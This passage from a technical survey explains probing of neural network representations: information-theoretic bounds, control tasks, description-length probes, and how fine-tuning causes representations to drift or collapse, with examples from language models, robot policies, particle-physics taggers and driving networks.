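The held-out loss has a precise connection to mutual information. Let $p(c\mid z)$ be the true probability of label $c$ given representation $z$. The probe's expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E[-\ln q(c\mid z)] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb E[-\ln p(c\mid z)]}_{H(c\mid z)} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb E\!\left[\ln\frac{p(c\mid z)}{q(c\mid z)}\right]}_{\text{misfit of the probe}}.$$

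The first part, $H(c\mid z)$, is the uncertainty about the label that remains even for an ideal decoder. The second is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least $H(c\mid z)$. Subtracting both from the label entropy $H(c)$, the uncertainty before anyone looks at the representation, gives the bound that Pimentel and colleagues use:

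$$H(c)-\mathbb E[-\ln q(c\mid z)] \;\le\; H(c)-H(c\mid z) \;=\; I(c;z).$$

For example, one probe predicted the parts of speech of English words from the representations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The label entropy was 3.61 bits and the probe's held-out loss was 0.23 bits, so the representation contained at least roughly 3.4 bits of information about the part of speech.

The bound applies to the expected loss on fresh data, which a test set only estimates. It doesn't hold for the training loss, which can fall below $H(c\mid z)$ because the probe was fitted to those labels. The test loss can also fall below $H(c\mid z)$ if the test set contains near copies of training examples, or if the best of many probes is picked by test score. The held-out loss gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so a probe that does no better than guessing shows only that the mutual information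 is at least zero, which is always true.

### What a probe would find in the digit task

If the two digits in the earlier handwritten addition task are independent and all ten values are equally likely, a probe that assigns equal probability to each value of the first digit has a loss of $\ln 10 = 2.303$ nats.

Now suppose that a representation of both images keeps only their sum. A sum of 0 leaves one possibility for the first digit, a sum of 5 leaves six and a sum of 9 leaves all ten. If $n_s$ pairs of digits have the sum $s$, that sum occurs with probability $n_s/100$ and an ideal probe then loses $\ln n_s$. The average is

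$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{s=0}^{18} n_s \ln n_s = 1.811 \text{ nats}.$$

The probe's loss is 0.49 nats lower than that of guessing, and its best possible accuracy is 19%, compared with 10% for guessing. With a large test set, that difference would be highly statistically significant. Yet the digits are not separately represented anywhere, and an image pair showing 2 and 7 has exactly the same representation as one showing 5 and 4.

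A network that always gives the right sum has to keep the sum until the end, and the sum gives some information about the first digit. On any such network, a strong enough probe will therefore get a loss below 2.303, the loss from guessing uniformly among the ten digits. A probe could reach 1.811 from the sum alone, so only a loss below 1.811 is evidence that the layer contains more information about the first digit than the sum does.

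| What the layer holds | Accuracy when read as intended | Ideal loss of a new probe, first digit | Ideal accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| both digits, in the intended code | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| both digits, in a code where every digit has the wrong name | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| both digits, but 5 stored as 2 | 90% | 0.139 | 90% |
| only the sum | no slot to read | 1.811 | 19% |
| nothing about the digits | no slot to read | 2.303 | 10% |

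The second row can arise when the head is trained, because a learned head can undo the renaming and still give the right sums. If a slot puts a probability of 0.99 on the wrong digit and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, reading it as intended gives a loss of 6.8 nats per digit, far more than guessing would. A retrained linear probe learns the new names from a few labelled examples, and its loss falls to nearly zero. Held-out loss therefore measures whether the digits can be recovered. A designer who wants to know whether the slots can be read as intended has to score the original reading separately, without retraining.

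The held-out loss also depends on which slots the probe takes as input. If the network has swapped the two slots, a probe trained on only the first slot gets no information about the first digit, and its loss stays at 2.303. A probe trained on both slots recovers the digit fully.

### Why a later layer can have a lower loss

The data processing inequality implies that no layer can contain more information about a digit than the image does, but probe losses and errors still tend to fall from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio's linear probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, had an error of 99% on the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last.

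Part of that fall comes from how the researchers set up the probes. To save memory, they averaged each channel over the whole picture, which left the probe on the input with three numbers, one per colour, and the probe on the last block with 2,048. But the error also fell between blocks with the same number of channels, for example from 77% to 51% across the six blocks with 1,024.

The explanation is that a linear probe can only use information in certain forms. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Choose a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed decoders, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty for that family is the lowest expected loss that any member achieves:

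$$H_{\mathcal V}(c\mid z)=\inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E[-\ln q(c\mid z)].$$

Usable information is the improvement over the best member that ignores $z$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(z\to c)=H_{\mathcal V}(c)-H_{\mathcal V}(c\mid z).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible decoder, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the quantity can be much lower, and computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, from which a reader learns nothing about the subject until someone decrypts it.

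For example, suppose a layer holds two independent fair bits, and the property is their XOR, meaning whether they differ. No weighted sum of the bits predicts this, so the best linear probe has a loss of 0.693 nats, the same as guessing, although the two bits determine the answer. If the next layer computes the XOR and puts it in one unit, a linear probe on that layer has a loss of zero. Both layers have 0.693 nats of mutual information with the property, but the information a linear probe can use rises from zero to 0.693 nats. A probe with a small hidden layer would have a loss of zero on both layers, so it would not detect this difference.

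A linear probe's loss also depends on how the layer encodes the sum of two digits. If the layer has a separate unit for each of the 19 sums, the probe can get arbitrarily close to the ideal loss of 1.811. If the layer stores the sum as a single number, the probe's loss stays above 1.811 because it can't sharply separate the digits that are possible for a given sum from those that aren't.

Since the fitted probe is one member of its family, its expected loss is at least $H_{\mathcal V}(c\mid z)$. For families that can output the plain label frequencies,

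$$H(c)-\text{expected held-out loss}\;\le\; I_{\mathcal V}(z\to c)\;\le\; I(c;z).$$

The gap on the left depends on the amount of data and how well training went. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information from a sample shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, provided the family isn't too complex. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for mutual information in high dimensions.

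### Baselines and conditional probing

A probe's held-out loss is informative only when compared with another loss. A comparison with the loss of a constant guess accounts for unequal label frequencies. Belinkov also recommends comparing the probe with an estimate of the best achievable performance, such as that of a separate network trained to predict the property from the raw input without any frozen layers.

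A probe on the input alone tests whether the property was just as easy to read before the network processed it. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. For English parts of speech, the loss was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, but BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT's vectors also identify the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information as fastText's. The cases where BERT did worse therefore show how far probes trained on limited data can fall short of the bound.

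Probing an untrained network with the same architecture tests whether training mattered. In Alain and Bengio's experiment with handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% within a network that still had random parameters. Without this baseline, a designer who found 2% error in a trained network might have credited training with the whole improvement.

Subtracting a baseline can mislead if the baseline and the layer know different things. Suppose the baseline is the sum of the two digits and a layer reveals only whether the first digit is a 7. Alone, the layer reduces the uncertainty about the first digit by 0.325 nats, which is less than the 0.491 from the sum. The subtraction gives −0.17, as if the layer were worthless. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the baseline $B$ to both probes, as Almudévar and colleagues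 later did with the true concepts:

$$\text{loss of a probe on } B \;-\; \text{loss of a probe on } B \text{ and } z \text{ together}.$$

In the example, the loss falls from 1.811 nats with the sum alone to 1.533 with both the sum and the layer. The difference of 0.28 nats estimates how much usable information the layer has beyond the sum, and a layer that held only the sum would add none.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of fixed word vectors and two higher layers that take the sentence into account. Measured by simple subtraction, the first of the two higher layers had 0.04 bits more part-of-speech information than the second. Conditioning on the word vectors halved the gap to 0.02 bits. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve such layers, part-of-speech information that the word vectors lacked persisted much deeper than earlier measurements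 had suggested. The information that faded was already in the word vectors.

When probing an intermediate representation for its intended meaning, the most informative baseline is often one that predicts that meaning from the final label alone. If adding the representation lowers held-out loss below this baseline, the improvement can't come from the label alone.

### Random labels and selectivity

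A part-of-speech probe can predict a word's label by reading grammatical information from the representation, or by recognising the word and recalling its usual label. To measure how well a probe can do the second, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from a set of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

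| Probe on ELMo's first sentence-dependent layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 points on the random one. Dropout, the most common way to constrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity, but a very small hidden layer did.

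Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first sentence-dependent layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

All these scores come from sentences outside the training set, but a probe can still get 92.8% of random labels right because the same words occur in both sets. If Hewitt and Liang had split the data by word, the control accuracy would have dropped to chance, since nothing predicts the random label of a new word. For a property such as a word's usual part of speech, splitting by source and running a control task address the same weakness.

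Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that random labels can't be in the representation. If a layer identifies each word, it also determines any fixed label for that word, so success on the control task depends on the layer as well as the probe. The paper tests a different kind of probe, which works by prompting the language model. This probe scored 74.48% on the random labels and would rank last by selectivity, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

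Belinkov notes that the method suits properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply it elsewhere. Street scenes, for example, don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so a control for them needs some other recurring feature that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a feature to test probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will work when researchers copy it into another run. Early positions in the chain succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting the position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1, so they must be detecting something besides the position.

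### How much effort the probe needs

Probes trained on two different layers may both reach a held-out loss near zero, even if one needs 50 labelled pictures and the other needs 50,000. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations.

In their online version, the sender and the receiver agree on a kind of probe and a training procedure. The first block of $n_1$ labels goes out without a model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

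$$L = n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\log_2 q_i(\text{labels in block } i+1\mid\text{representations}),$$

where $m$ is the number of blocks and $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ of them. Every block after the first gets its score from a probe that has not seen it. The description length is thus a sum of held-out losses, beginning with a probe that has had 0.1% of the data. If the layer has a simple structure, the probe learns it early and the later blocks are cheap.

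Voita and Titov repeated the random-label test on ELMo's fixed word vectors. The probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of ten probe settings, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On parts of speech, ELMo's first sentence-dependent layer scored 97.8% with a description length of 192 kilobits, and a version with random weights in that layer scored 95.7% with 294 kilobits.

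Another version, the variational code, measures the number of bits needed to send the probe's parameters and then the labels. The two versions agreed in Voita and Titov's experiments, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the variational code often gave much looser estimates. The online code is also easier to add to an ordinary probing experiment. With either version, researchers still have to choose a family of probes, as Hewitt and colleagues point out.

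### Simple or powerful probes

Many researchers prefer the weakest probe that works. A linear probe has no hidden layers in which to compute the property, and fitting it is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) recommends minimal probes unless there is a reason for more complexity. It argues that if only a highly non-linear probe succeeds, the property may be computable from the representation without being encoded there in any meaningful sense.

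Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the best probe they can train, however large, because a better probe gives a tighter bound. They consider it a false choice to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has "just learned the task". They also object to penalising memorisation, because knowing a language involves memorising many words.

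The bound supports them on one point. No probe, however powerful, can have an expected loss on fresh data below $H(c\mid z)$, because a probe can add computation but no information about the example beyond what $z$ contains.

Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that a perfect probe would teach us about English and nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different representations, so an ideal decoder could recover each sentence from its representation. The representation therefore contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They infer that the field needs a proper definition of how easy information is to extract, and they leave that to others. Hewitt and colleagues conclude, more convincingly, that mutual information was never the right target. They treat the choice of probe family as a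 hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the property.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the equation for the probe's loss to defend Hewitt and Liang's question. The loss equals $H(c)-I(c;z)$ plus the misfit, so it can be lower because the representation carries more information about $c$ or because the probe fits better. They also compare control tasks, which randomise the labels, with the method of Pimentel and colleagues, which replaces the representation with a simpler one. They find that the two methods have nearly the same error in theory, but their experimental support is weaker. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy versions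 of a single criterion correlated about as poorly, but that is better evidence that the criteria are noisy than that they agree.

A year later, two members of the 2020 team, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), revised their position. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* defines information relative to a learner who has seen a limited number of examples. By this measure, processing can add information, and a representation can even make predictions worse. With very little data, probes on BERT's high-dimensional vectors overfitted and did worse than guessing from the label frequencies. With unlimited data, the measure converges to mutual information if the probe family includes the true relationship, and to usable information if it doesn't. Pimentel and Cotterell recommend plotting the information against the amount of training data. Voita and Titov's online code sums similar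 quantities.

There is still no agreed rule for how complex a probe should be, and Dimofte and colleagues report both linear and non-linear probes. At the layer they chose, these were 80% and 86% accurate for one model and 50% and 62% for the other, where guessing would give 25%. Ferreira and colleagues suggest varying the probe's complexity and trusting a comparison between layers more if it holds across that range.

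The choice of probe depends on the question. A designer who fears that an encoder has merged two digits should use the strongest probe available, because any success in telling them apart on fresh data proves that the information survived. If the question is whether the head could use the digits, the probe should be no more powerful than the head. Success then means that the head could extract the digits, though it may not use them.

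## Probing studies before and after end-to-end training

An encoder and a head can change their shared code together without changing the final loss, so further training on a final task can break a probe that used to work even when the network has lost nothing. To see whether this happens in practice, researchers probe a network, train it further and probe it again. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, where a network trained on one task is trained further on another, usually with a low learning rate.

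### Telling lost information from a changed code

In the earlier example, a network stores a car's position and speed as 3 and 1. If further training makes it store their sum and difference instead, an old probe that reads the position from the first number gives 4. A new probe, trained on labelled examples from the new network, gives 3 again. If the network had kept only the speed, and speed and position were unrelated, the new probe would have failed too.

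Comparing an old probe with a new one separates these two cases. A further test shows how the code changed. Researchers run the same unlabelled inputs through both versions of the network, which gives pairs of representations, $z_i$ from before and $z_i'$ from after. They then fit an affine map (weighted sums plus constants) that turns the new representations back into the old ones:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\;\sum_i \lVert A z_i' + b - z_i\rVert^2.$$

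The old probe then takes $Az'+b$ as input instead of $z'$. In the car example, the fitted map would return half the sum as the position and half the difference as the speed. Labels are needed to score the result but not to fit the map.

With a linear probe and enough pairs, this procedure amounts to finding the weighted sum of the new representation's components that best predicts the old probe's score. The realigned probe is a linear probe on the new representation, so it can't be more accurate than the best new one. But its success is more specific evidence, because a map fitted without labels can't learn the property from some other clue.

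| Old probe | Old probe after realignment | New probe | What happened to the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | works | kept in its old code |
| fails | works | works | drift: an affine map undoes the change |
| fails | fails | works | drift of a more complicated kind, or the new probe relies on other features |
| fails | fails | fails | collapse: lost, as far as this kind of probe can tell |

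A gain shows up in a different comparison, between new probes trained on each version of the network.

### Early studies of fine-tuned language models

The first studies mostly used new probes, so they could detect lost information but not drift. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and identifying which words in a sentence depend on which others (parsing). They then trained new probes for eight linguistic properties. The table shows the F1 score before fine-tuning and the change afterwards for four of these properties, and includes a BERT with random parameters for comparison.

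| Property | Before | Inference | Question answering | Parsing | Random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Phrases | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Relations between named things | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not erase linguistic information, and the last column supports this. They also describe the drops as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, about 0.7 points, but the largest drops are three or four times that size, so some properties probably did become a little harder to read.

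They also measured how similar the representations of different words were to each other before and after end-to-end training. Training on the inference and question-answering tasks mainly changed the top layers, while training on parsing changed the network from about the fifth of its twelve layers upwards.

Other probes found larger losses. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) used 68 probing tasks and reports that BERT encoded the properties less precisely after fine-tuning to identify a writer's native language. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) tested factual knowledge by having each layer fill in blanks. Fine-tuned models had lost some of this knowledge, and the amount depended on the kind of task rather than the size of the dataset. Models trained to rank search results lost the least. But a model trained on another task may lose the ability to fill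 in blanks even if it retains the facts. The extended version, *BERTnesia* (2021), attributes part of the apparent forgetting to this mismatch between the fine-tuning task and the probe.

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "representational collapse" in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* to describe the loss of generally useful information when a model trains for one task. In one experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether a film review is positive, froze it, and trained new linear layers for six other language tasks. In another, they trained a model on the reviews and then on three more tasks in turn, and after each step checked how well a new linear layer could still judge reviews. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst representations in both experiments. Their remedy adds slight noise to the input and penalises any resulting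 change in the output, which discourages large changes to the representation. The experiments compare fine-tuning methods with each other, so they are better evidence of differences between the methods than of a large loss from ordinary fine-tuning.

Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, designed a training loss to distinguish losing information from encoding it differently. Penalising all distance between old and new representations would also penalise harmless changes, such as a rotation. They therefore use the best map from a chosen family to bring the new representations as close as possible to the old ones, and penalise only the distance that remains. If the family contains only the identity, every change is penalised. If it is very flexible, a map can reconstruct the old representations of the training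 examples even after serious damage, so the penalty has little effect. Their two versions beat the other methods on 10 of 13 tasks.

Because large language models learn from text that nobody has fully examined, researchers seldom know exactly which abilities a model had before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training small models on artificial strings in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. A model first learned to count letters, mostly *a*, and then trained only on counting *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred one more time than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

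After fine-tuning, new linear probes could usually still read the number of *a*s from the intermediate layers, even when the model no longer gave that number as its answer. With a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability. Jain and colleagues call what fine-tuning added a "wrapper" around an ability that is still there. Probe accuracy dropped only when the learning rate was higher and the model's earlier training had rarely included counting *b*.

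Models that write short children's stories showed much the same result. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, one model put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a model that had never trained on twists. After both models trained for 30 steps on stories with twists, the share rose to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the other. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept something that made relearning faster.

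### Information kept in a new code

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used all three kinds of probe. Companies that deploy language models can use linear probes as low-compute alarms for things such as harmful requests, and may keep the same probes when the model changes. Duan trained probes for four properties on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models and tested the old probes. Each of the 2,520 test cases combined a model, property, update, layer and random sample of the probe's training data.

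Updates that only stored the parameters less precisely, to save memory, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, although it trained only a small set of added parameters. Roughly one old probe in seven fell below an AUC of 0.70 (random guessing scores 0.5).

The information had mostly survived. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan tested realignment on a separate set of 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC or scored above 0.70. Recovery was well above this standard for personal information, the property whose probes failed most often. Its old probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861,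 from an original 0.855. When Duan fitted the realignment map on mismatched pairs, the probes got worse, so the repair depended on matching each input with itself.

Probes for whether a prompt deserves a refusal were the most stable, even though some of the fine-tuning specifically trained refusal. A probe can therefore remain stable even when the related behaviour changes a lot.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) reports stronger drift in small language models. In all three runs, probes that matched a model at one point in its training fell almost to chance within 1,500 more steps. Probes also failed in all six transfers between models that started from different random parameters. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs restored performance in all nine cases. Only three of these cases involve further training of the same network, so the evidence about the effects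 of further training is limited.

Dingeto also tested simpler maps on three of the failed probes. A rotation, which keeps all distances the same, recovered about half of the loss. Recovering nearly all of it required a map that also stretched or mixed 16 to 64 directions. This is more freedom than in the car example, but far less than a general map between representations has.

### Robot policies inside and outside their training domain

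Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, studied Pi0, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. For each of four sets of ten simulated tasks, they fine-tuned it on the tasks in sequence, mixing in stored examples of earlier ones. In familiar scenes, success on earlier tasks fell by at most 2.6 percentage points on average. In scenes with a change such as a new camera angle, different lighting or another starting position, success fell by 16 to 48 points as training went on.

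They then trained linear probes to predict the three-dimensional positions of the gripper and the object the robot had to move. Probes trained on familiar scenes were tested on both familiar and changed scenes, without retraining. They also trained a new probe on the changed scenes. They scored each test with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average position, and negative for anything worse.

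The transferred probe had the lowest score of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. For the object, its median $R^2$ was −1.32 in the layers that combine vision and language and −3.33 in the layers that produce movements. A score of −1.32 means a squared error 2.3 times that of guessing the average. With new probes, scores recovered in most cases, though usually not to the level in familiar scenes. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the positions are still in the representation but in a form that the familiar-scene probe can't decode. Object position is the better test, because the policy receives information about the arm's state as input.

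This comparison is between two kinds of scene, not two versions of the network. Moving the camera could shift the representation without further training, and linear probes often extrapolate badly. The percentages also combine all stages of training, so they don't establish that fine-tuning caused the mismatch.

Ruiz and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by running identical recordings through the network just after it had learned a task and again at the end of training. The representations had changed more for the altered scenes than for the familiar ones. The difference was very small in the part that processes images (at most 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1) and largest in the part that produces movements. But they used recordings from different stages of training for the two kinds of scene, and they warn against relying on the exact size of the difference.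 All the results come from one policy and one training run per set of tasks.

### Information lost, and a training remedy

Dingeto also reports cases where new probes fail. In one experiment, a language model was trained with an extra loss that pulled each intermediate representation towards an imperfect reconstruction of itself. Whatever the reconstruction left out counted as an error, so training removed it. New probes lost accuracy at every strength of this loss that Dingeto tried, while the model predicted text as well as before. Because the extra loss caused this collapse, the result isn't evidence that ordinary end-to-end training has the same effect. It does show that a network can lose information that probes could read without its predictions getting worse.

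The proposed remedy, RECAP, uses intermediate supervision. During training, small linear classifiers predict, from a chosen layer, the content that the designer wants to keep there. Training minimises their loss together with the loss for predicting text, so the network changes until a linear classifier can recover the content. Dingeto measured success only with new probes trained afterwards, because the network and its original classifiers could develop an encoding that only those classifiers can decode.

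In models trained on artificial stories, these probes read the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs, and the loss for predicting text rose by 0.001 nats. Dingeto then tried the method on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, with 64 common words as the content. The probes predicted whether each word had appeared in the recent text with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The loss rose by about 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, perhaps because the layer has only 768 numbers to store them in.

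The classifiers can reach a low loss even when the method has failed. Most of the 512 words are absent from any given passage, so an early version got a low loss by always predicting "absent", and new probes could not detect any of the words. Giving more weight to the words that were present fixed this. The method improved probes only for the chosen words.

A second experiment more closely resembles training a module with labels and then training the whole system on its final output. Dingeto removed the classifiers from the finished model and continued training it only to predict text. The table shows how well new linear probes performed during this training.

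| Steps without the classifiers | Was the word in the recent text? (AUC) | Which word stood eight places back? (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 99% |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 17% |
| 2,000, in a model that never had classifiers | 0.77–0.79 | 14% |

Most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. The same thing happened on new text of the kind the model had trained on before, so a change of text wasn't the cause. Using the classifiers at every tenth step preserved much more, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 and an accuracy of 89% after 2,000 steps. Each condition had only one run. The probes were linear, so some of the information may have survived in a form that a more powerful probe could detect.

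### Information gained without labels

End-to-end training can also make a quantity readable that nobody labelled. Particle physics offers good examples because physicists have exact formulas for many quantities that might help with a task. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and a common task is to separate jets that come from top quarks from those that come from lighter quarks or gluons. One useful quantity is the jet's invariant mass $m$, which follows from the energies $E_i$ and momenta $\mathbf p_i$ of its particles (in units where the speed of light is 1):

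$$m^2=\Big(\sum_i E_i\Big)^2-\Big\lVert\sum_i \mathbf p_i\Big\rVert^2.$$

In *End-to-End Neural Networks for Top Quark Tagging Contain Hidden Representations*, Crovella, Gleyzer and colleagues trained a network to identify top quarks using only features available in raw data, such as the energies of the particles. A linear probe could then read the invariant mass from its hidden layers, although the mass was not in the training data. Top quarks are heavy, so the mass helps to identify them. But the mass is a fixed function of energies and momenta, so a probe on the input or on an untrained network might have done nearly as well. The abstract of their conference talk gives no scores or baselines with which to check this.

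In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) probed a different network for the same task. Their probe predicted jet mass with an $R^2$ of 0.88 before the first attention layer (the layers that combine information from different particles). One layer later, the $R^2$ was 0.97, and it then stayed flat. Their network also receives the mass of every pair of particles as an input, which makes the jet's total mass easier to compute.

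Quantities that describe a jet's internal structure are better evidence of a gain. One of them, $D_2$, indicates whether the energy is concentrated in two clumps. Because it is related to the mass, Rai and Ganguly first removed the part that the mass predicts. The probe's $R^2$ for the remainder rose from 0.37 before the first attention layer to 0.81 at the end, and for a measure of three clumps it rose from 0.14 to 0.53. Some of the increase could still come from depth alone, since Alain and Bengio found that probes can improve from layer to layer even in an untrained network.

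Two-clump measures became easier to read from the network than three-clump ones, with a best $R^2$ of 0.95 compared with 0.80. Physicists would have chosen three-clump measures for the task, because a top quark decays into three quarks. Rai and Ganguly think the network mainly detects the W boson, a particle that appears during the decay and itself splits into two quarks. A designer who had labelled a layer "three-clump structure" in advance would have been somewhat wrong.

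One way to test whether training affects what probes can detect is to compare networks trained on different tasks. *Interpretability Study on Deep Learning for Jet Physics* (2019) reports that networks trained to recognise top quarks or W bosons gave high probe scores for jet mass and width, while networks trained to separate quarks from gluons gave high scores for the number of particles. The networks all took the same kind of input, so the final task evidently influenced which quantities could be read by probes.

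The architecture also affects what information the features retain. *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (2026) examines networks whose features are designed not to depend on how fast the observer moves along with the jet. Probes on these features could not recover a particle's angle to the beam, which does depend on the observer ($R^2$ of about −0.03), but they recovered a measure of two-clump structure with an $R^2$ of 0.65. Two networks without this restriction retained substantial information about the angle.

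### What decides whether information survives

How well probes can read information after end-to-end training seems to depend largely on whether the final task needs it. Training on parsing made phrases easier to read, and training on top quarks did the same for jet structure. In Dingeto's experiment, probe scores fell close to those of a model that had never had the classifiers. Text prediction alone apparently supports that much information about recent words, and the rest depended on the extra loss.

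But a network can keep information it no longer uses. Fine-tuned BERT models kept most of their grammatical information, although Merchant and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models often solved their tasks without using it. Fine-tuning probably changed the networks too little to remove it. Duan's models also kept their information, and their training changed only a small set of added parameters, whereas Dingeto's model had all of its parameters trained on 131 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The letter-counting experiment is the only one here that varied both the learning rate and the usefulness of the old ability. It found a clear loss only when the learning rate was higher and the old ability was a poor fit for the new task.

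There is little evidence on modules that a designer first trains to represent something specific, such as the positions of cars, and then trains end to end with the rest of the system. Dingeto's word experiment is the closest match, but a 160-million-parameter language model may be a poor guide to a driving system. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's driving concepts also got worse when they added end-to-end data, but they scored the concepts directly and did not train new probes, so drift and loss would have looked the same. A designer can avoid that ambiguity by saving a copy of the encoder before end-to-end training starts, because fitting a realignment map requires the old representations.

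## Evidence from driving, planning and latent-reasoning systems

Some larger systems also have a stage whose role the designer chose before training. Driving networks have one for perceiving the street, some game-playing programs have one for predicting future positions, and some language models replace written reasoning with vectors. These systems are closer to practical use than networks that add digits, but correct answers for their intermediate stages are harder to obtain.

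### The shared view inside a driving network

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, a network that Guan and colleagues describe as a turning point because it organises every stage around the final plan. UniAD combines the pictures from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a grid of 200 by 200 cells with 256 numbers per cell. The usual perception, prediction and planning stages draw on this grid. Besides tracking road users, the perception stage marks lanes, crossings and the drivable area, and the prediction stage also estimates which parts of the street will be occupied. The planner outputs the car's path for the next three seconds.

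A cell's position has a fixed meaning because it corresponds to a place on the street, but the 256 numbers inside the cell have no assigned meaning. The stages also pass each other vectors, such as one for each road user, instead of finished boxes. During training, small decoders turn these vectors into boxes and lanes, and the loss compares the results with human labels. This is intermediate supervision, but the vectors can still carry extra information, as leaky concept units do.

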